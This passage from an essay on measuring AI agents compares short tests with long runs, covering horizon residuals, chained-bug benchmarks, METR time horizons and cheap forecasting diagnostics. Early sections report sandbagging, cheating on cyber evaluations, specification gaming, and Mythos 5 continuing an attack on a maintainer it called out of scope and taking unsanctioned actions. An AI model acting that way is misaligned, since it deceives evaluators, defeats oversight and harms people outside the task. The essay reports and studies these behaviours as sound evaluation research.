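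The definition also requires people to accept the instruction to do their best, and a model may not do the equivalent. Developers worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. Clinical psychologists check for this in people by looking for scores below chance. On 50 two-option questions, someone who guesses every answer should get about 25 right and has only about a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness*, a 2026 study of small models told to underperform, found that they favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so this check could miss their sandbagging.

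A model can also score above its ability by cheating. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. More effort may increase cheating, since *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a weak positive relationship between how much models reason and how often they exploit flaws in a task.

### Does a short task matter if agents don't get bored?

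A short trial gives people little time to tire, but there is no demonstrated equivalent of fatigue or boredom in agents. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, and a new run can start without any trace of the last one. Agents may still do worse as a run goes on for reasons other than a loss of interest, such as a buildup of mistakes.

AI agents' behaviour can change in other ways during a run. Järviniemi and colleagues found that as Mythos 5 got further into the task, it became more likely to describe the software maintainer as simulated, although the evidence didn't support that description.

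They also found that models' answers to short questions differed greatly from their behavior in the task itself. They replayed the incident in a simulation and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. An explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they had said that an attack would harm real people.

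A brief set of questions would therefore have been a misleading predictor of what these models did. But the questions differed from the task in kind as well as length, much as the Army's written tests differed from its hands-on ones.

### One success in five, or five out of five?

Because agents' results vary from run to run, developers often give an agent several attempts at a task. Under best-of-several scoring, the agent passes if any attempt succeeds, while under every-time scoring it passes only if all of them do. This distinction sounds like the one between maximum and typical performance, but it is different. Other scoring rules fall between these two, and the choice of rule can greatly change an agent's pass rate. The table assumes five independent attempts.

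| Successes required out of five | Agent that succeeds 80% of the time | Agent that succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 99.97% | 83% |
| At least 2 | 99.3% | 47% |
| At least 3 | 94% | 16% |
| At least 4 | 74% | 3% |
| All 5 | 33% | 0.2% |

With an 80% success rate, the chance that all five attempts fail is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so at least one succeeds 99.97% of the time. The chance that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or 33%.

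The 30% column resembles a real case reported in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, which quotes the institute as saying that a newer version of Mythos Preview had "completed" two simulated cyberattacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other. Reporting an attack as completed on this basis is sensible for showing that it is possible, since an attacker may need only one success, but the same standard would be a strange way to describe an agent that handles customers' refunds.

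The attempts may not be independent. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 80% under both rules. The gap between the two scores therefore reflects how much the agent's results vary across attempts at the same task.

Both scores can come from the same five runs under the same conditions, but the psychological distinction depends on a change of conditions. A best-of-several score is closer to a personal record than to a level someone can produce on demand. Typical performance is an average, so its nearest counterpart is the 80% success rate, not the 33%.

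Mixing up the two distinctions could hide a drop in performance between tests and ordinary use. Suppose that an agent succeeds 80% of the time in tests but only 60% of the time in ordinary use. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts barely changes, from 99.97% to 99%, while its chance of succeeding in all five falls from 33% to 8%.

### What is left without motivation?

The distinction may apply to AI agents because their tests tend to be brief, carefully tuned and recognizable as tests, while much of their everyday work has none of these features. A test score may therefore predict that work poorly, as timed trials did for the cashiers.

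One argument against applying the distinction to AI agents is that the psychological theory explains the gap by motivation, and agents have no established counterpart to motivation. Operators set much of an agent's effort. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points to simpler causes than boredom for why an agent does worse at work than in a test, such as different tasks and more unusual cases. Causes other than motivation might also have explained the gap among the cashiers.

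Some cashiers slack off more than others, but copies of one model with the same settings have no such lasting differences. Checking whether a test ranks agents correctly therefore requires comparing different models or setups. Runs of identical copies can still turn out very differently. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

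Agents' rankings can change between test and work even if the agents have no motivation. In a hypothetical example, one agent solves 80% of tasks with a large token budget and 50% with a small one, while another solves 70% and 65%. The first scores higher on a test that allows the large budget, but the second is the better choice for a company with a small token budget. Rankings of how well agents behave could also change if one model recognizes tests and behaves better in them while another behaves the same everywhere.

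The practical distinction between performance in a test and performance at work therefore still applies to agents, and both still need to be measured on the same tasks and in the same way. The expectation that a short, observed test will mostly reveal ability, because everyone tries hard in it, was only partly right for people and does not carry over to agents. The size and even the direction of the gap between agents' test and work performance have to be measured in agents, not inferred from the correlation of 0.42 between people's maximum and typical performance.

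## How does success on short stages relate to success on a long agent run?

An agent can succeed much less often in a long run than in a short test, even with the same prompt, tools and working conditions. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons.

An agent is less likely to repair four bugs in a program than one, even if each repair is equally hard, because it has four chances to fail. A longer job may also contain harder repairs, such as one with a vague error report. The agent's earlier work can also make later repairs harder. For example, its change for one bug might break code that another repair depends on, or a long record of old commands might distract it.

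Short tests can measure how often an agent fails at each stage. But each test starts from a clean state, so it can't show how earlier work harms later work. To measure that harm, researchers have to compare short tests with full runs.

### Multiplying the stages

Peng and colleagues start with a prediction they call the product baseline:

expected success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is the agent's chance of passing one stage when the earlier stages are complete. The agent starts the stage from a checkpoint, a prepared state of the files, the conversation and the remaining budget. If the agent has an 80% chance of completing each of the four repairs, its expected chance of completing the whole job is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

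The horizon residual compares this prediction with what happens in full runs:

horizon residual = ln(expected success / observed success)

If the agent completes all four repairs in 10% of full runs, the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, which means the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted from its results on the separate repairs. A residual near zero means the prediction was about right, and a negative one means the agent did better than predicted.

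Researchers can also split the residual between the stages. In an example from Peng and colleagues, the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. These contributions correspond to the success rates below, where the rates for the full run count only runs in which the agent had completed every earlier repair.

| Repair | Success from a checkpoint | Success in the full run | Contribution to the residual |
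|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The largest loss appears at repair 3, but its cause may be earlier. The agent could have made a clumsy change in repair 1 that passed that repair's tests and caused problems only at repair 3.

Measuring a residual takes many full runs. With 50 attempts at each separate repair and five successes in 50 full runs, the approximate 95% interval around the residual of 1.41 is 0.5 to 2.3. About 90% of the variance comes from the full runs, so more short tests would hardly narrow the interval.

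### Why the residual doesn't identify a cause

A residual of 1.41 has several possible explanations. The agent may have damaged the files, lost track of the goal, or skipped a check that would have caught an early mistake.

The setup of the short tests can also produce a positive residual. At a checkpoint where the task is to fix the date parser, the agent doesn't have to work out where the problem is, as it might in a full run. Four separate tests may also allow more total time and retries than one long run. Scoring errors matter too. Peng and colleagues cite an audit in which a judge disagreed with 1.4% of the results from automatic tests written by hand, but with 32.4% of the results from tests taken from old software projects.

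To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They could clear the conversation but leave the agent's files alone, or repair the files and keep the conversation. Comparing runs that happened to differ can mislead. In SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of very long software projects, the agent condensed its conversation partway through 71 runs. None of those runs succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. Condensing may have removed something important, or the runs that needed it may already have been failing.

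Recovery from errors can push the residual below zero. Suppose the agent tests the whole program at the end of the full run, notices any failed repair, and fixes it half the time. Its chance of success on each repair rises from 80% to 90%, and its chance of completing all four rises to 0.9⁴, or 66%. The residual is then ln(0.41/0.66), or −0.47. The separate tests didn't measure this recovery because each one ended before the agent could discover its mistake.

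Recovery can also hide harm from earlier work. Suppose that an agent's earlier work lowered its chance of success on each repair from 80% to 60%, and that the agent later fixed half of its failures. Its final success rate would again be 80%, so the residual would be zero even though the earlier work had made every repair harder.

Averaging across tasks before multiplying can even produce a negative residual by itself. Suppose a benchmark has an easy task and a hard task, each with two stages, and the agent always passes each easy stage but passes each hard stage half the time. Its average success per stage is 75%, and squaring that gives a prediction of 56%. But the agent completes the easy task every time and the hard one 25% of the time, so its actual average is 62.5%. Researchers can avoid this error by multiplying within each task before averaging across tasks, as Peng and colleagues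 recommend.

*Benchmarking the Residual* proposes a procedure that none of the studies it reviews had carried out in full. Two benchmarks come close by comparing the same agents on separate stages and in continuous work.

### Bugs that depend on earlier fixes

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) arranges 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects in 100 chains, nearly all three bugs long. The official fixes within a chain change overlapping files, functions or classes, so a bad fix for one bug can interfere with the next fix.

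Seven models worked on the chains, each with three ways of managing a growing conversation. In one condition, the researchers installed the official fixes for all earlier bugs before the agent started the next one. In another, the agent kept its own earlier changes to the code but began each bug with a fresh conversation. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from the official fixes and 36.5% when they started from their own changes. All 21 combinations of model and conversation method did worse when starting from their own changes.

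GPT-5.5's results by position, averaged over the three conversation methods, help to explain why.

| Starting state | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official fixes installed | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Agent's own earlier changes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

By elimination, the decline in the bottom row comes from the state of the code that the agent had produced. Harder bugs can't explain it, because the later bugs were easier than the first when the agent started from correct code. Having more chances to fail can't explain it either, because the researchers scored each bug separately.

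In one chain, from the amaranth project, the official fix changes four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. The next bug involved two of those three, and all eight of its tests failed. More often, agents changed too little. In a chain from the MONAI project, the official fix changes five files, but the agent edited only the two named in the bug report. It later made the right change for another bug but still failed a test because the supporting changes were missing.

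Among the later failures that the researchers could trace to a single shared file, about nine times as many came from an agent doing too little as from an agent doing too much. It is unfair to blame the agents for some of these failures, because Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the tests for a later bug sometimes require changes that nobody could have inferred from the earlier report.

They also count 318 of 663 failures on second and third bugs (48%) as "chain errors", meaning that the same model had fixed the bug from the correct state. This figure is weaker evidence than the comparison by position, because it mixes damage from the agent's earlier changes with luck. If an agent had a 60% chance of fixing a bug from either state, then 60% of its failures after its own earlier changes would be on bugs it had fixed from the correct state, even if those changes did no harm.

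Success on whole chains fell much less than success on single bugs. From correct starting states, agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains on average. This figure is effectively a product prediction, since the agents attempted each bug separately. When they inherited their own changes, they completed 17.0% of chains, so the horizon residual is ln(20.0/17.0), or 0.16. The rate fell in 17 of the 21 combinations, stayed the same in two and rose in two. The increases were one or two chains out of 100 and could easily be chance, though Jin and colleagues think they occurred because a good fix leaves useful context for the next one.

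The two results are consistent if an agent does worse on later bugs mainly because it failed at earlier ones. An agent that fails at the first bug can't complete the chain, so doing worse on the later bugs lowers the share of bugs it fixes but not the share of chains it completes. GPT-5.5's figures support this explanation. It fixed about 28% of third bugs and completed about 23% of chains, so roughly four in five of the third bugs it fixed were in chains where it fixed every bug.

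The product baseline was therefore fairly accurate for someone who needs the whole chain fixed. That accuracy may not hold for much longer jobs, in which small flaws in successful fixes have more time to cause trouble. The 58.9% would have badly misled a company that values each fix separately.

Keeping the conversation from one bug to the next raised the average share of bugs fixed only from 36.5% to 36.9%, though GPT-5.5 improved from 42.2% to 46.8%. Remembering its earlier work may help an agent understand the code, but it doesn't undo the damage.

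### Months of development in one run

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, used larger stages. They took the real development history of seven open-source projects in five programming languages and grouped the changes into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. A milestone changes 27 files on average. Some milestones depend on others, so the agent receives a new one only after submitting the ones that come before it.

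In the separate condition, agents started each milestone from the project's official code. In the continuous condition, they built on their own code from earlier milestones. Scores were above 80% in the separate condition, but the best continuous score was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the scikit-learn project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% in the separate condition and 21.1% in the continuous one.

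These scores give partial credit, so they are not success rates. Each score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either one is low. Recall is the share of the required new tests that the agent makes pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass.

Suppose a milestone requires 17 new tests to pass and 6,218 existing tests to keep passing, roughly the benchmark's averages. An agent that makes 15 of the new tests pass and breaks nothing scores 94%. If it also breaks 30 existing tests, less than half a percent of them, its score drops to 50%. So the fall from 80% to 38% doesn't mean that agents completed half as many milestones. Under the stricter standard that every test must pass, no agent completed more than 13.37% of the milestones in continuous work.

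For the same reason, researchers can't use 80% and 38.03% in the horizon residual formula, which requires probabilities of success. Peng and colleagues add that researchers would first have to combine the separate results along chains of dependent milestones.

The two parts of the score show that, as the runs continued, agents kept implementing new features at a fairly steady rate but broke more and more of what already worked. They could still do the next task, much as in ChainSWE, but increasingly had to build on faulty code. The milestones they fully completed were mostly early ones.

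Agents' effort also changed during a run. In the first half, they often needed fewer steps per milestone than agents starting from scratch because they already knew the code. They needed more steps later as the errors accumulated, and near the end some edited frantically while others gave up early. So earlier work can both help and hurt an agent, and a short test that starts from scratch measures neither effect.

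Both benchmarks are already out of date. The newest models in ChainSWE are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the newest in SWE-Milestone are Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither includes Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which UK AISI examined after the July incident. Newer models may leave fewer faults behind, and the gap could be quite different for them.

### Do earlier mistakes cause new ones?

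In the coding benchmarks, an early mistake changes the files the agent has to work with. A mistake might also hurt the agent's later work just by being in the conversation. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task so simple that almost nothing else could go wrong.

Researchers gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main experiment had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

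The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error couldn't automatically cause a new one. Accuracy fell as the researchers inserted more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so the length of the conversation alone did little to reduce their accuracy. Their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

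Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Language models learn to continue a text in the way it would most likely go on, and a text full of wrong sums may be likely to go on with another wrong sum.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because they worked out each sum afresh and didn't refer back to their old answers. Many current agents also reason before acting, so the experiment is weak evidence that they suffer from self-conditioning. It does show that the content of a history can lower accuracy, which the coding benchmarks couldn't separate from damage to the files. (GPT-5 took part only in a test of how many additions a model can do in one turn. It managed 2,176, the most of any model in the study, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.)

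Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for causes in more realistic tasks. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and they collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it, so repeating a failed action 50 times doesn't make a task longer. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes at least eight actions. To make longer versions of a task, they inserted necessary steps or joined several tasks together.

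A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. On a trial set of 40 runs, its labels agreed with a human's with a kappa of 0.84 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Two humans agreed less closely, with a kappa of 0.61. In longer tasks, more of the failures involved bad planning or forgotten instructions.

This pattern suggests what to investigate, but it can't separate the three reasons for lower success. An inserted step may be harder than the original ones. A longer task also has more instructions to forget, so forgetting would become more common even if the chance of forgetting each instruction stayed the same. And the judge assigned its labels after the run had failed, so it may have labeled a forgotten instruction as the cause of a failure that would have happened anyway.

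Wang and colleagues mention simulated robots that reliably move one block but fail completely when a task takes three steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time should complete three steps 73% of the time, so extra chances to fail can't explain such a steep decline. Either the later steps were harder to begin with, or the earlier steps made them harder.

### Time horizons and half-lives

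Researchers can also study the effect of task length without dividing tasks into stages. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time.

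*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the horizon measure, found a doubling time of 207 days, or about 3.4-fold growth a year.

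METR (2026) explains that a horizon describes how much human work a model can replace with a 50% chance of success, and that models usually finish much faster than people. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours. METR also warns that the figures are imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

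The trend is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. Some of these times come from only a few people, and others are estimates because nobody finished the task. Plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

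Why should success fall with length at all? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent might face the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, with the minutes measured in human working time. The horizon would then work like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks:

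success = 2^(−task length / horizon)

This is the product baseline again, with each minute treated as a stage with the same risk of failure. It predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time will be 0.32 times its 50% horizon.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas the half-life model, which assumes a constant risk of failure, predicts about three times. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. A constant risk would have put the second figure at 44 minutes, so GPT-5 failed at short tasks more often than the half-life model predicts from its 50% horizon.

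A curve that drops quickly and then flattens seems to mean that agents are most likely to fail early in a task. Ord came to this view in February 2026, writing that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". If so, an agent that got through the first hour of a long run would be less likely to fail in the second.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours. The risk of failure within each task stays constant.

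| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 2 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 4 hours | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The average falls by 28 points between 15 minutes and one hour, but by only 9 in the next hour. The decline slows because, at the longer lengths, the agent has already failed nearly all the hard tasks and the average depends on the easy ones. The agent's risk of failing a given task does not fall as it works.

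METR's tasks do seem to differ in this way. In its repeated runs, 83% of the sets of attempts at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Zhao cites this figure from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which also found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

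Repeated attempts offer a better test of how the risk of failure changes within a task. If the risk is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as to succeed once at a two-hour task. If the risk rises as the agent works, success at the two-hour task is less likely, because the agent is more likely to fail in the second hour than in the first. Zhao therefore compared how often pairs of runs both succeeded with how often single runs succeeded on longer tasks.

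None of the main analyses showed clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. In the older of METR's two public data sets, the results suggested a rising risk for all five of the strongest models. In the newer one, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising risk in the basic analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed while being timed.

Even a clear result could mean either that risk rises during a task because errors build up, as they did in SWE-Milestone, or that a task taking a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent from the start. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so its data can't separate these explanations. An experiment could do so by stopping agents at several points in one long task and repeating each version many times.

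The shape of the curve matters most to someone who needs an agent to be reliable. The table starts with a 27-hour horizon and estimates the horizons at higher success rates under two assumptions. The first is a constant risk of failure. The second is a Weibull curve, a common model of survival, with a shape parameter of 0.67. That value fits GPT-5's two figures and lies within the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Zhao cites from an earlier analysis of leading models.

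| Required success rate | Task length, constant risk | Task length, Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 3 minutes |

These are extrapolations, and Kwa and colleagues had too few tasks to measure horizons even at 95% reliability. The two curves agree exactly at 50% but differ about eightfold at 99%. A company that wants to leave an agent unattended therefore needs to run many trials on tasks like its own to measure the agent's horizon at the reliability it requires.

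## Have short diagnostics forecast how agents do on long runs?

Running an agent on many long tasks is expensive. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 tasks in which an agent repairs a real bug. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) estimates that each task costs $1.19 to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, or about $595 for one attempt at all 500. At the same prices, the 100 short questions it uses to forecast the result cost less than $2 in total.

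The evidence so far suggests that short diagnostics can rank agents roughly correctly when their abilities differ widely. They are much worse at separating agents of similar ability, and there is little evidence that a specially built diagnostic forecasts better than a model's overall benchmark score. Like hiring tests, the diagnostics range from signs of an underlying ability to samples of the work itself.

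### Cognitive tests

The tests least like an agent's work come from psychology laboratories. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, turned 13 psychological tasks into text and gave them to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In the n-back task, for example, a model reads a series of letters and reports whether the current letter matches the one two or three places earlier. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, examined the inner workings of 15 models as they did the same task. Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), in *Staying on Task*, built Long-Transduction, a test in which a model works through a long list of records, for example by sorting the identifiers on each line.

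None of these three studies compared test scores with agents' success on long runs, so they provide no validity coefficient. They only suggest what might go wrong in a run.

The psychological tasks may also not measure the same things in models as in people. In the two-back version of the letter task, the models reported a match for 33% of ordinary non-matching letters, compared with 7% for people. In another task, models classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer. Of the 54 models, 37 always bet the same amount, including Gemma3 27B, which was right 87% of the time and always bet low. Hou and colleagues then labelled the bets A and B and tried the labels both ways round. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so their bets depended mostly on the label and were a poor measure of confidence.

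The n-back task is meant to test working memory, but a model doesn't have to remember the letters, because they all stay in its input. Models still do worse the further back they have to look. Gong traced the problem to what happens after a model finds the right letter. When a model missed a true match in the two-back version, its most important attention heads (the parts that pick out earlier text) were still focused on the right letter about 84% of the time, and sharpening that focus made little difference. Removing half of the information about which letters were in the other positions improved performance in 42 of 43 cases, so the models were mixing up the right letter with the others.

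The record of a long agent run also contains many similar items, such as old versions of a file or old error messages. The same kind of interference might cause mistakes there. This is a guess, because the largest of the 15 models had 14 billion parameters and all of them answered questions about single letters.

Long-Transduction is closer to office work. Willette and colleagues give the example of an agent that must check 20,000 invoice lines without skipping one. Seven models took the test at every length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting both input and output, and their average accuracy fell by 63% between the shortest and the longest. The best of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fell from 91% of records correct to 55%, and it got every record right in 41 of the 240 longest documents. Nemotron 3 Super and Falcon-H1 scored almost the same at the shortest length, 71% and 72%, but scored 14%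 and 4% at the longest.

The models often produced a properly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, so they were still sorting but had lost their place. Without line numbers, accuracy on the longest sorting and lookup tasks was about two thirds lower.

A low score may still predict an agent's work poorly. Willette and colleagues told the models not to reason before answering, and an agent with programming tools would probably sort the identifiers with a short script. They also note that the test leaves out planning, choosing tools and recovering from mistakes.

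### Ordinary benchmark questions

Song and colleagues did check their forecasts against agents' results. They took 14 models with known scores on four agent benchmarks and collected the same models' answers to more than 44,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, planning and reading web pages. For each agent benchmark, they chose 100 questions that models with higher agent scores tended to answer correctly, also giving some weight to how well each question distinguished between the models in general. They then used regression to forecast a model's score on that agent benchmark from its 100 answers.

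This works like the empirically keyed biodata that some employers use, and any such method needs testing on new cases. If the answers were just normally distributed noise, about 45 of the 44,000 questions would still have correlations above 0.80 or below -0.80 with the agent scores of 13 models.

Song and colleagues therefore left out each model in turn, used the other 13 to choose the questions and fit the regression, and then forecast the omitted model's score. The intervals in the table are rough because they treat the 14 models as independent.

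| Agent benchmark | Average error, in points | Correlation of forecast and result | Rough 95% interval | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions that need web research) | 5.8 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.93 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing bugs) | 2.1 | 0.61 | 0.12 to 0.86 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (bugs with images) | 2.2 | 0.80 | 0.47 to 0.93 | 85% |
| SWT-bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.93 | 90% |

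These are good results for such a short test, but the intervals are wide. Small samples are a common problem in this research. A correlation of 0.80 from ten models has a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.95, which could mean anything from a weak forecast to an excellent one. With fifty independent models, the same correlation would have an interval of about 0.67 to 0.88.

The same paper shows why forecasts need to be tested on unseen models. Song and colleagues tried the lasso, a standard method that selects questions and fits their weights in one step. It reproduced the 14 models' scores on SWE-bench Verified perfectly, but its forecasts for models left out of the fitting correlated only 0.16 with their actual scores.

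The lasso's nearly worthless forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were off by only 2.8 points on average because the models' scores were so close together, so the 2.1-point error in the first column is less impressive than it sounds. Across all four benchmarks, PACE was off by 3.8 points on average, about half the 7.5-point error of a version of the lasso whose forecasts had no rank correlation with the results.

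The method's choice of questions is sometimes puzzling. To forecast SWE-bench Verified, where the agent works only with text, it chose 63 questions about visual puzzles and screenshots of web pages. Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions separate the 14 models, whereas short coding questions don't because most of the models already do well on them. That is plausible, but with so many questions and so few models, some questions may have been chosen by chance. The forecast would probably be too low for a new model that is excellent at code but poor with images.

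There are two other reasons for caution. The newest Anthropic model among the 14 is Claude Opus 4.6, so the method still needs testing on models such as Opus 5.5, and Song and colleagues say developers should refresh the set regularly. The agent benchmarks also use fairly short tasks. A task in SWE-bench Verified is a single bug repair, much like one stage of a ChainSWE chain. Forecasting success on such tasks is useful, but it leaves out the damage an agent's earlier work can do to its later work, which the horizon residual is meant to detect.

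### Pieces of an agent's work

*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) presents a diagnostic that looks more like a work sample. It tests base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or act as agents. Because such models can't complete an agent run, Qin and colleagues cut successful work by people and agents into 5,982 questions about software work and online research. In one kind, the model reads the first steps of a bug repair and picks the best next step from several options. In another, it writes the next command.

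They compared the scores of base models with the SWE-bench Verified results of the finished versions, and reported a strong positive correlation for both sets of questions. They did not choose the questions to fit those results, so overfitting is less of a danger than with PACE, but they didn't test the relationship on a fresh set of models. The correlation was stronger when they left out the tasks with very long texts, though this could be luck and would need to be checked on other models. Some of the questions come from SWE-bench Lite, which draws on the same collection of bugs as SWE-bench Verified, so familiarity with those software projects could raise both scores.

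One model shows how such a test can go wrong. GLM-4.5 scored zero on writing the next command in a bug repair, while its smaller sibling GLM-4.5-Air scored 27%. The scoring required an exact match with the recorded command, so the zero probably reflects the form of the answers. With that zero included, GLM-4.5 came eighth of the 14 base models on the software questions, just behind the far smaller Qwen3-8B. Yet Qin and colleagues place the finished GLM-4.5 among the best models on SWE-bench Verified. (Exact matching also penalizes a model for a different command that would have worked equally well.)

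They argue that ordinary benchmarks predict poorly by comparison. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. This resembles range restriction in hiring. By Thorndike's formula, a correlation of 0.90 across all models falls to about 0.53 among models whose test scores are only 30% as spread out.

So MMLU may forecast better across models in general than Qin and colleagues' figures suggest, but it wouldn't help a company choose between those six models.

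### Short tasks and long ones

The short test most similar to a long run is a shorter task of the same kind. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted the tasks into four groups by how long a person would need. With three attempts per task and two agent setups, this came to 23,392 runs. The table gives success rates with the simpler setup. The last column covers all software tasks that would take a person more than half an hour.

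| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 2 hours or more | Longer software tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 67% | 77% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 80% | 82% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 80% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 52% | 21% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 34% | 12% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 55% | 12% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74% | 56% | 70% |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 8% | 1% |

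Khanal and colleagues emphasize that the models' ranking changes with task length. GLM-4.5 Air is first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest. Qwen3 30B is one point ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on the shortest tasks and 20 points behind on the longest. Each long-task figure has a margin of error of about nine points, so the 20-point gap is too large to be chance.

But the first two columns correlate 0.91, so the short tasks forecast the overall order well. Of the 45 possible pairs of models, 34 are in the same order on both, eight reverse, and three are tied on one of them. All eight reversals involve models within about seven points of each other on the short tasks. (Khanal and colleagues write that Llama 3.3 70B climbs to third or fourth place on the longest tasks, but their own figures put it sixth.)

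The high correlation depends heavily on the weak models at the bottom of the table. The four strongest models are within two points of each other on the short tasks. The top scorer on those did worst of the four on the longest tasks, so the short scores would not have helped anyone choose between these models.

A correlation of 0.91 also leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one model's success rate. For a model that succeeds on 76% of the short tasks, which is about average, the best straight-line forecast for the longest tasks is 52%. With only ten models to fit the line, the 95% range around that forecast is about 22% to 82%. The forecast might be precise enough to shortlist a model, but not to approve an agent for unattended work.

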